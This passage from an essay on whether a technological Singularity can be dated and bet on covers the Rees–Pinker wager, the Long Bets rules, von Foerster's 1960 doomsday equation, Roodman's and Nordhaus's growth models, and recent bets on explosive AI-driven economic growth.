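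The timing, however, favoured Pinker. If Rees had put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% for the 18 years from 2003 to 2020, spread evenly, then after 14 or 15 years without one, the chance in the remaining years would have been only 11 to 14%. Yet the two men staked equal sums. Rees may have thought that the danger was rising. Ostertag writes in *All We Have Is Each Other* that Rees believed biological research had become so powerful and widespread that a catastrophe was inevitable.

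Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone, by official counts. This met the bet's conditions on the number of deaths and the dates, but the cause remained in dispute. Rees should win if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker should win if it passed to people from wild or farmed animals without any researcher's help. A more accurate death count cannot settle this, and the records or samples that could may no longer exist.

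*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article in the *New Statesman*, asked in June 2021 whether it was time to name a winner, but the bet stayed open. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley reported that a decision was due at the end of that month. He expected Rees to pay, but thought this would probably be the wrong result. His seems to be the latest public report on the bet.

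The wording did not make clear how certain the adjudicator had to be. Suppose the adjudicator puts the chance of a laboratory origin at 60%. If Rees has to prove his case beyond reasonable doubt, Pinker's chosen charity gets all $400. If Rees only has to show that a laboratory origin is more likely than not, his charity gets all of it. If the adjudicator divides the money by probability, Rees's charity gets $240. The parties could have chosen among these rules in 2017, when neither knew which side each rule would favor. A Singularity bet that requires growth "caused by AI" would need a similar rule, because growth has many causes and economists may never agree on how much each contributed.

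### How Long Bets works

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly says its purpose is to make people more responsible for their predictions by keeping those predictions on a public list. Long Bets hosts Long Bet 1, the 2002 wager on the Turing test.

A forecaster publishes a prediction with a supporting argument and pays a $50 fee. The deadline must be at least two years away, and Business Insider notes that some predictions run for hundreds of years. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the forecaster. Both then put up the same amount, at least $200 each, and the foundation decides who won.

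Neither bettor can win money personally, because the Long Now Foundation invests both stakes at the start and pays them to the winner's chosen charity at the end. This prevents anyone from refusing to pay, as Kozdrowicki did. It also helps the foundation operate in "a nation that outlaws private gambling", as *The Rules of Long Bets* puts it. If the charity no longer exists, the winner picks another, and if the winner has died, the foundation may choose the closest substitute.

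Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, quotes the foundation's statement that it takes half of the growth on the invested money to maintain the service. jefftk (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, asks how confident you would have to be for a bet to bring your charity more than you could give by investing your stake separately.

Suppose that each dollar grows to *G* dollars by the deadline. A stake of *s* invested separately becomes *sG*. In a bet, the two stakes earn 2*s*(*G* − 1) and the charity keeps half of that, so a win brings it 2*s* + *s*(*G* − 1) = *s*(1 + *G*). If you see no value in your opponent's charity, the bet is worthwhile only if your probability of winning is above *G* ÷ (1 + *G*). That assumes the foundation takes its half at the end. If it takes half of each year's growth, less money stays invested and the required confidence is higher. With growth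 of 5% a year, and leaving out the fee, the figures are:

| Length of bet | Confidence needed, half taken at the end | Confidence needed, half taken each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 62% | 64% |
| 20 years | 73% | 81% |
| 30 years | 81% | over 100% |

Even with equal stakes, then, a bettor needs more than a 50% chance of winning to break even. In a 20-year bet on the Singularity, the believer would have to put its chance at 73% or more and the sceptic at 27% or less, even on the lower-cost assumption. If someone's estimate fell between those figures, their charity would do better without the bet. On the higher-cost assumption, a 30-year bet would lose money even for someone certain to win.

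In the site's most famous settled bet, the investor Warren Buffett bet a hedge fund operator a million dollars that an index of large American companies would outperform a portfolio of hedge funds, after all fees, from 2008 to 2017. He won. The terms suited his claim unusually well, because he argued that the funds' high fees cancelled out any gains their managers made, and published returns could show whether he was right.

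The settled bets on science and technology are mixed. In 2002 the science journalist John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for superstring theory or any other unified theory of physics, and Horgan won. The software developer Dave Winer won a bet that blogs would rank above the *New York Times* website in Google searches for the top news stories of 2007. Outside technology, Long Now Foundation records include a failed prediction that a woman would join a major men's professional sports team in the United States by 2020.

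The person who bet against a breakthrough won two of these three bets, though three is far too few to give a success rate. A Nobel Prize is easy to verify, but it depends on a committee's caution as well as on physics. Prizes often come decades after the work, so Kaku could have lost even if somebody had found the right theory in 2010. Search rankings are just as easy to check, but they depend on how one company's software orders its results. Settled bets also tend to be short. Most bets about the 2040s are still open, so the record contains little about forecasts that far ahead.

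### Who bets, and on what

The wagers people remember are a poor sample of what believers and sceptics think. Levy said he normally bet only when he expected to win. Since both parties usually feel that way, bets go ahead only when each side thinks the other has accepted bad terms.

Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. Simon offered to raise the stakes to $20,000. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider replied by offering $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and less fertile cropland per person by 2004. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare directly. He compared their offer to betting on the condition of the track or the weather instead of on how well the athletes would perform.

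Researchers later scored the 15 trends and found that Simon would have lost 11. In *Truth Serum*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes their verdict that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on their own terms. Each side had therefore offered bets it would probably have won, which was possible because metals can become cheaper while carbon dioxide accumulates. Simon's reputation as the winner depends a good deal on which offer the other side accepted.

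Other negotiations produced no bet. In 2004 a magazine reported that the climate scientist Richard Lindzen was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. James Annan, another climate scientist, contacted him, and they exchanged proposals but could not agree on terms. Few failed negotiations become public, so the record of completed bets leaves out most of the odds that people refused.

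On Econlib, Caplan reported 21 wins and no losses in public bets, and argued that such a streak is almost all signal. In the latest bet he staked $100 against $50, so he needed a 67% chance of winning to break even. If all 21 bets had been at those odds and the odds had been fair, his chance of winning them all would have been about one in 5,000. But if he chose bets that he was 95% likely to win, that chance would have been 34%. The record is good evidence that Caplan can recognise a favourable bet, but weaker evidence about the questions he didn't bet on, and he admitted that he had not foreseen the pandemic.

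People also retell some results more than others. Kiel and colleagues note that most textbooks in environmental economics include the bet on metals. Few people have heard that in 1996 Simon bet $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over the next five years. Prices rose, and he conceded and paid after one year.

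## Can a literal mathematical singularity be dated and checked?

Simon and Ehrlich had no steady trend in metal prices to rely on, but world population had been growing faster and faster for centuries. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot extrapolated that trend in a *Science* article, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They calculated that the number of people would "approach infinity" on that day if growth continued as it had for two thousand years. This is a mathematical singularity, a point at which a formula gives an infinite value. The forecast did not involve machines, but nobody has given a more precise date for a singularity, and the date has now passed.

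### The doomsday equation

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the constants they found. With *N* for the population and *t* for the date in years, the equation is:

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

The power is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Halving the years left doubles the population, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after it 17, then 8, then 4. These times never add up to more than 67 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the final date. Exponential growth, by contrast, never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes equally long.

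The difference comes from how growth depends on size. If the growth rate stays the same whatever the size of the population, growth is exponential. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, because people can communicate and cooperate, and more of them can develop better ways to stay alive. With *C* for the constant 179 billion, and rounding the power to 1:

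d*N*/d*t* = *N*² ÷ *C*

This is hyperbolic growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) rewrites the equation in terms of 1/*N*, which falls by the same amount, 1/*C*, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when *N* becomes infinite. Anyone can test for hyperbolic growth by plotting one divided by the population against time and checking whether the points lie on a straight line.

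The equation can also be compared with the actual population. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the world population reached each billion from one to six, and *News just in* (2026), by the mathematician Sarah Hart, gives 2022 for the eighth. The middle column below shows the equation's value for the middle of each year.

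| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2022 | 41.6 | 8 |

For three decades after publication, the real population was slightly ahead of the curve. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern says the curve stopped being accurate in about 1993.

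Someone betting on the growth rate would have seen the equation fail more than ten years before someone betting on the number of people. The equation's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until the singularity, or about 1.7% for 1968. Real growth peaked that year at 2.1%, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and has since fallen by half. From about 1980 the equation required growth above 2.1%, faster than the world population had ever grown, while actual growth was slowing. This explains why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* can date the visible divergence to the late 1970s. But the fast growth of the 1960s had put the real population ahead of the curve, and the curve didn't catch up until the 1990s.

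### A birthday and a margin of error

The fit gave a date of 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a stated error of 5.5 years either way. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces a *Science* magazine report on the choice of an exact day. According to the *New York Times* in 1960, von Foerster searched the middle of this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth that was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek*, in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that the day was a joke and that "the science doesn't support that at all".

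The forecast can be checked now, although its margin of error, taken literally, runs from May 2021 to May 2032. If you move the singular date to May 2032 and keep the other constants, the equation gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, but the real figure is a little over 8 billion. The equation gives a population that can be checked for every date before the singular one. A sensible bet in 1960 would have been on whether the population would pass 12 billion by the middle of 2012, as the equation requires, rather than on an infinite population, which no census could count.

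The curve also could not have held to the end because, as demographers pointed out at the time, a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The equation reaches nine-month doublings in about May 2025, a year and a half before its final date. The public health expert Harold Dorn joked in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it was shown to be unreliable, but it took about thirty years for population totals to show this.

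### Did the authors mean it?

*Time* magazine took the article seriously. *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) contrasted von Foerster with mystics because he relied on "earnest and scholarly equations". In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found it harder to tell whether he was serious. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, never said publicly that the article was a joke, and never wrote about population again. In an early draft, people choked to death, which the authors changed to being "squeezed to death". When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

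Rocha (2026), who discussed the original article with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that it was tongue in cheek. On his account, von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and that people should limit population growth before the planet did it for them. This is an admirer's recollection, but the last section of the original article supports part of it. That section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and calculates that the birth rate would have to fall by about half.

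But the same article makes bolder claims, which gave readers good reason to take it for a forecast. It says that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and its authors, in 1960, to within about ten. It also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

The article predicts that population will reach infinity in 2026 if it follows a curve that reaches infinity in 2026. Popper accepted conditional predictions, but this one is true by arithmetic. Only the assumption that growth would stay on the curve could fail, and it did. A bettor in 1960 would have had to ask the authors whether they believed that assumption and at what odds they would bet on it.

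### What failed

The curve fit even the past imperfectly. Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found slower accelerating growth until about 1700, which would have reached infinity only in the year 3130. Then the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The hyperbola fits well from 1700 to 2000 and, if extended, reaches infinity in 2030, close to the original date. But a fit that covers three centuries and begins with a large change of pace supports an extrapolation less than a law that had held for two thousand years would.

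The date also depends on which data the formula is fitted to. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later date because it fit the distant past better, and reported that no significant deviation from the formula was clearly observable yet. With the 1960 constants, the formula predicted a population of about 11 billion in 2010, but the actual population did not reach 8 billion until 2022, so the formula could be kept only by changing its constants.

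Yakovenko's alternative replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. This forecast is easier to test than the original, and it already looks doubtful. He starts from 8.06 billion in mid-2023, and growth of only 0.9% a year would take the population past 8.23 billion by the end of 2025. Hart cites a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

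The proposed explanation for the growth is that more people produce more ideas and more food, and more food allows more people to live and have children. The second part no longer holds. Hart reports that annual births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people, and that women now have 2.2 children on average instead of five. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the article did allow for it and correctly estimated how far births would have to fall. It suggested that governments might have to use laws or heavy taxes, whereas much of the change came from families' own decisions.

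In the same week that the report in *Science* magazine appeared, the economist Javier Birchenall called the failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". This is a fair judgement on extending the curve, but it leaves open whether more minds produce ideas faster, which is the link that matters for a Singularity driven by machines. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation that is valid only while the feedback from population is weak. The feedback is strong close to the singular date, so the formula breaks down before that date.

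### From people to output

Population growth slowed, but the world economy kept growing, so later authors looked for a singularity in economic output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that world output from 1 CE to 1973 closely follows a constant divided by the square of the number of years left before the singularity. On this curve, output quadruples each time the remaining years halve.

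Johansen and Sornette had already fitted curves to United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period, and stock market indices that included the Dow Jones back to 1790. A simple hyperbolic curve with a free date gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for another American index. They considered these dates unreliable because the data were so noisy. Adding waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches gave 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow Jones. To test the stability of the result, they repeated the population fit after removing or adding a few data points. Seven of the eight versions agreed on 2052, give or take ten years. The eighth, which stopped at 1970, gave a clearly different answer.

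The waves improved the fit but added constants that could be adjusted. A second solution for population put the date at 2079. For the Dow Jones, the authors threw out most of the fits because some constants fell outside the range they thought reasonable. The agreement between 2053 and 2056 is therefore less impressive than if two independent methods had produced it.

Johansen and Sornette wrote that singularities "are always mathematical idealisations" which in reality foreshadow a change of regime, so they did not expect infinite population or wealth. They expected friction and the limits of a finite planet to smooth out the peak, and they took the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. This is a reasonable way to interpret a physical formula, but it makes the forecast very hard to refute, because faster growth would count as evidence that the singularity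 was approaching and slower growth as evidence that it was already being smoothed out.

They did make one set of forecasts that can be checked. Their curve put the Dow Jones at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to take the extrapolation near the singularity with a "hand-full of salt". The index ended 2020 at about 30,600, so the first forecast was wrong. For the second to come true, the index would have had to more than triple in six years.

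### Roodman's 2047

David Roodman made the most careful attempt, in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. His estimates of world output run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) to about $74 trillion in 2019. Earlier authors had fitted smooth curves, but Roodman used a model with random shocks, so that plagues and wars could push output off its path for centuries. He hoped that this would allow for an infinite economy without making one inevitable.

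It made hardly any difference. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a chance of only 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never goes to infinity. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median date is 1527, so in a typical rerun of history the explosion would have happened almost five centuries ago. The 95% range covers the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fit, but not the possibility that the model is wrong, which is the main thing a bettor would worry about.

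Roodman tested for that by fitting the model only to data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than about nine in ten of the simulated paths, and all four results since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break with the past, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

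A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to some power *δ*. Any *δ* above zero leads to infinity on a finite date, and the time remaining is:

years left = 1 ÷ (*δ* × current growth rate)

For von Foerster's curve *δ* is about 1, and growth of 1.5% a year in 1960 gives 67 years. The figures on Roodman's smooth curve imply a *δ* of about 0.56 and growth of more than 6% in 2019. But world output took 19 years to double before 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula gives nearly 50 years, which moves the date to the late 2060s, just beyond the end of Roodman's range. The model gives an earlier date because it calculates growth from the size of the economy and does not adjust for recent growth being slower than that size would suggest.

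Roodman also explained why such growth is plausible in economic theory. Suppose output equals ordinary inputs, such as workers and factories, multiplied by technology, and both start at 1. If investment raises each to 2 in one generation, output becomes 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation raises each by 4, to 6, and output becomes 36. In the third generation, each reaches 42 and output is 1,764. Output has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize for his growth models, joked that claiming a quantity will eventually pass any limit is different from claiming it will do so "before Christmas". His models avoided such accelerating growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever people invest in it.

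Roodman does not believe output will become infinite either. New ideas take time to spread, and this alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he let growth use up natural resources, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he concludes that the world economy tends towards instability and that "the credible range of future paths seems wide". This conclusion is sensible but much less specific than "2047", so it would be hard to bet on.

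### Nordhaus looks for the approach

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like as it approaches a singularity, rather than extending a curve to its end. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which a journal published in revised form in 2021, he treated the Singularity as a large acceleration of growth that occurs when computers and software replace other inputs. In his main simulation, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes it, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when capital gets cheaper. If it is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth speeds up even if the pace of innovation stays constant.

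The process is slow. At an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker must rise 32-fold to double the ratio of capital's income to workers' income. If capital improved by 10% a year, this would take about 36 years, or less if firms also bought more capital.

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from this model and compared them with economic data. Two passed.

| What should happen | What the data showed | Passed? |
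|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising slowly | Yes |
| The price of capital goods falls faster and faster | The fall was not speeding up | No |
| The stock of capital rises relative to output | It was falling slightly | No |
| Computers and software make up a growing share of capital | Their share was rising slowly | Yes |
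| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | No |

Even the two trends consistent with an approaching singularity would take about a century to reach singularity levels. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, summarizes its conclusion as "not before 2100".

Economists can repeat these tests every year, which is a large advantage over a forecast of a distant date. But the tests are designed to detect a gradual approach, so they could miss a self-accelerating loop inside a few laboratories, which might hardly affect wages or capital shares at first. The data also predate the recent wave of AI, and extrapolating them in a straight line will miss any later acceleration. The results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin.

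### Dates for a Singularity driven by machines

The expiry of the 2026 date is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the old feedback loop broke around 1960 because growing wealth stopped producing more people, and therefore more researchers, at the same pace. AI could restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also uses falling birth rates to explain why growth accelerated for 10,000 years but income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs steadily more researchers. On that view, one can consistently expect no acceleration without AI and a large one with it.

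But the expiry does count against anyone who gives a date because a curve fits the past. Von Foerster and his colleagues noted that they extrapolated only 4% beyond their data. Roodman extrapolated 28 years from 12,000 years of data, which is a far smaller fraction. Both comparisons are misleading because each curve doubles infinitely many times in that short stretch, while the data contain only finitely many doublings.

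A date that came true would be ambiguous too. If output exploded in 2047, that would support the view that growth feeds on itself, but the curve doesn't include machines, and some other technology could have been responsible. If AI caused a sudden explosion in 2032, that would prove believers in machine intelligence right but contradict the smooth curve, which implies growth of only about 12% that year. The curve can be checked before either date, because it requires world output to double between 2019 and about 2028, a condition that wagers on growth thresholds can use.

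The formula for the years left also shows what someone would need to measure to date an intelligence explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that AI software is improving by 100% a year. If *δ* is 0.1, the formula leaves ten years. If *δ* is 0.05, it leaves twenty, and if *δ* is zero or less, the software may go on improving but never reaches a singularity. The value of *δ* for AI has to come from measurements of how much faster AI research goes as the AI systems doing it get better, not from twelve thousand years of human output.

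## Can it be stated as a threshold in economic growth?

A bet on growth needs a finite threshold, because no statistical office will publish an infinite figure for world output. On Roodman's smooth curve, for example, output is growing by 30% a year in about 2041, six years before it reaches infinity, and economists could check whether growth had reached that rate. Since 2023, several people who expect AI to speed up growth enormously have bet money on thresholds like this.

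### Four wagers

Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of two bets made by Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, one against Caplan and the other against Ted Sanders. Barnett beats Caplan if, by 1 January 2043, gross world product after inflation exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in any single year. The 30% rise matches the definition of explosive growth in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. Against Sanders, Barnett also wins if the world's consumption of primary energy (energy in its raw form, such as coal or sunlight) exceeds 130% of its previous peak in a single year. That would help him if machines started building machines on a huge scale and nobody could price what they made. Caplan got the better deal, because Barnett put up a fifth of the money in each bet but has only one way to beat Caplan.

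Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, chose a level of output instead of a yearly growth rate. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, explains that Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was undecided about whether the change would be good or bad. Karnofsky therefore wins if, in any year through 2044, gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. AI need not be the cause, so he would also win if a nuclear war halved output.

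To grow fourfold in twenty years, output must rise by 7.2% a year (4^(1/20) ≈ 1.072). That is far below Barnett's 30%, but faster than the world economy has ever grown. The best year in modern records was 1964, at 6.58%, according to Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?*, a question on a website where people trade forecasts for play money. Twenty such years in a row would multiply output by only 3.6. Growth would also have to speed up soon. If it stays at 3% until 2034, output must grow by 11.5% a year for the remaining ten years. If it stays at 3% until 2039, output must grow by about 21% a year for the last five.

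The largest of these bets dates from August 2026 and concerns only the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, real gross domestic product per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its earlier peak.

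| Bet | The believer wins if | Deadline | Believer's stake | Sceptic's stake | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett v Sanders | World output or energy use is 30% above its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett v Caplan | World output is 30% above its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky v Caplan | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |
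| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v Moll and Ho | US output per person is 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

MacAskill's 20% chance over seven years is a bolder forecast than Barnett's 20% over nineteen. If the chance is the same every year, MacAskill's works out at about 3% a year and Barnett's at about 1.1%. The lower threshold may explain much of the difference, and so may the choice of a single country, because one country's output can jump in a way the whole world's does not.

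One side can win one of these bets and lose another on the same facts. If world output grew by 7.2% every year to 2044, Karnofsky would win and Barnett would lose. If it grew by 3% a year until 2041 and then jumped by 30% in 2042, Barnett would win, but output would be only 2.1 times its 2024 level. If US output per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would reach two and a half times its starting level, but MacAskill would still lose.

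The deadlines matter just as much. If output follows Roodman's curve to infinity in 2047, it passes four times its 2024 level in about 2036 and reaches 30% annual growth in about 2041, so Karnofsky and Barnett both win their bets. If the slower growth of recent decades delays infinity to 2068, those two events come in about 2048 and 2062, and both men lose even though the theory behind the curve is right.

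### What each clause prevents

The August bet began as an exchange on X. Moll proposed it on 14 August, MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and they worked out two further clauses on 15 August. The calculation at its centre is:

growth = (GDP per person in a given quarter ÷ the highest GDP per person in any quarter at least a year earlier) − 1

The fast-growth side wins if the result is 15% or more for any quarter up to the last one of 2033.

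The rule about the earlier peak, which Moll posted, stops a recovery from counting as a boom. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 in a depression and returned to 100 a year later, annual growth would be 25%, but growth from the earlier peak would be zero. A milder version of this happened during the pandemic, when world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021, which left it only about 3% above its 2019 peak. Barnett's bets have the same rule, as does Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, which covers the years before 2035.

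Calendar-year averages can hide a boom that falls across two years, so the bet uses quarters instead. Suppose that output per person is flat until the middle of 2030, grows by 3.7% in each of the next four quarters, and is then flat again. Over those four quarters it rises by 15.6%, enough to win, but the average for 2031 would be only about 11% above the average for 2030.

The parties named one data series, the quarterly figure for real GDP per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so neither side can switch to a more favorable one. The BEA adjusts real GDP for inflation; otherwise, a year of 15% price rises would win the bet. Dividing by population prevents the believers from winning through mass immigration.

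MacAskill added the rule that the population includes humans only. This protects his side against the real possibility that the government will one day count AI systems as part of the population. Counting 100 million of them alongside 340 million people would lower output per head by 23% overnight, concealing a boom that the AI systems had caused.

The clause on close calls accounts for revisions to growth estimates. The BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. Normally the bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, but if a release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third estimate. With $300,000 at stake, this prevents a first estimate of 15.1% from settling the bet if the third is 14.8%. A first estimate of 15.6%, which is outside that range, settles the bet at once, even if it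 is later cut to 14.9%.

That last point follows from the rule on revisions, under which new data never reopen a settled bet. Without it, the losers could ask for their money back years later. The rule leaves a gap, because the BEA also revises older figures every year. On a literal reading, the fast-growth side would win if a 2032 revision raised recorded growth for some quarter of 2030 from 14.2% to 15.6%. If the BEA abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter decides, but the parties have not yet chosen one.

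The title mentions AI, but none of the terms do, so the bettors avoided the problem that stalled Rees and Pinker, who could count the deaths but not establish their cause. However, growth caused by something other than AI could also win the bet. The US economy grew by almost 19% during the wartime mobilisation of 1942, and output per person rose by well over 15%. A similar mobilisation before 2034 would win MacAskill's side the full payout.

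EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), relying on the economist Arnold Kling, reported in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side of the bet and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's. Moll now stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, double the August amounts at the same odds.

### Why both sides accept four to one

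Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. The disagreement has also lasted for years. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes forecasts collected by the economist Tom Cunningham, who divided the forecasters into AI insiders and "Economists and Institutionalists". The two groups are still far apart, and the article suggests that their starting beliefs differ more than their beliefs about AI.

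In Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and economist Matt Clancy disagreed widely about what would happen to growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that it would become explosive, and Clancy gave 10 to 20%. If those figures carry over to Barnett's threshold, Besiroglu should back Barnett as long as he sees more than a 31% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.65) that such automation will come early enough to affect growth before 2043. Clancy should back Caplan even if he is certain that it will.

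Barnett argues that the number of AI workers can grow much faster than the number of human workers. Raising a child takes two decades, but a factory can make chips quickly, and copying software costs almost nothing. More AI workers would also invent better AI workers, and Barnett expects this loop to continue until physical limits stop it, by which point growth would be very fast.

Caplan replies that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that political ones are the worst. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when builders can wait a decade for permits. The threshold in his bet is only a 30% rise, so showing that output won't double isn't enough. But permits could easily hold growth below 30% as well.

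Many economists expect bottlenecks even without regulators. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that the economy is limited by its weakest links. If machines do most tasks quickly and people still do the rest slowly, the slow tasks limit total output. US output per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all of the weak links, but that this may take decades.

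A simplified case shows how demanding the thresholds are. Suppose that every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, that AI takes over a share *s* of the work at no cost, and that every displaced worker moves to the work that is left. Output then rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If AI takes over half of all work and the displaced workers find other jobs, output doubles. To raise output by 15% in one year, AI would have to take over 13% of all work that year, and to raise it by 30%, 23%. In practice, many displaced workers would be unemployed for a while, which would raise the share needed. Better technology in the remaining jobs would lower it.

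So the pace of automation decides the bet. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, point out that doubling output in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while 16.6% a year would make a country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They consider growth of 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. They argue that it would require five things at once:

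- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the things that AI automates
- buyers for the extra output, and firms willing to invest in producing it
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value
- explosive progress in technology because AI automates research

If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all five holding would be 17%, a little below the bet's break-even point. At 80% each, it would be 33%, and MacAskill would have the better side. The list shares a weakness with Nielsen's three steps, because a sceptic can lower the product by splitting a condition in two. The conditions are also not independent, since AI that automates research would probably automate much else. The last condition has to overcome the falling productivity of research. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation,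 argues that this decline seems to severely undercut forecasts of explosive growth.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. GDP growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even that might not meet MacAskill's threshold, because if the population grew by 0.5% in the same year, output per person would rise by 14.4%, just outside the band for close calls.

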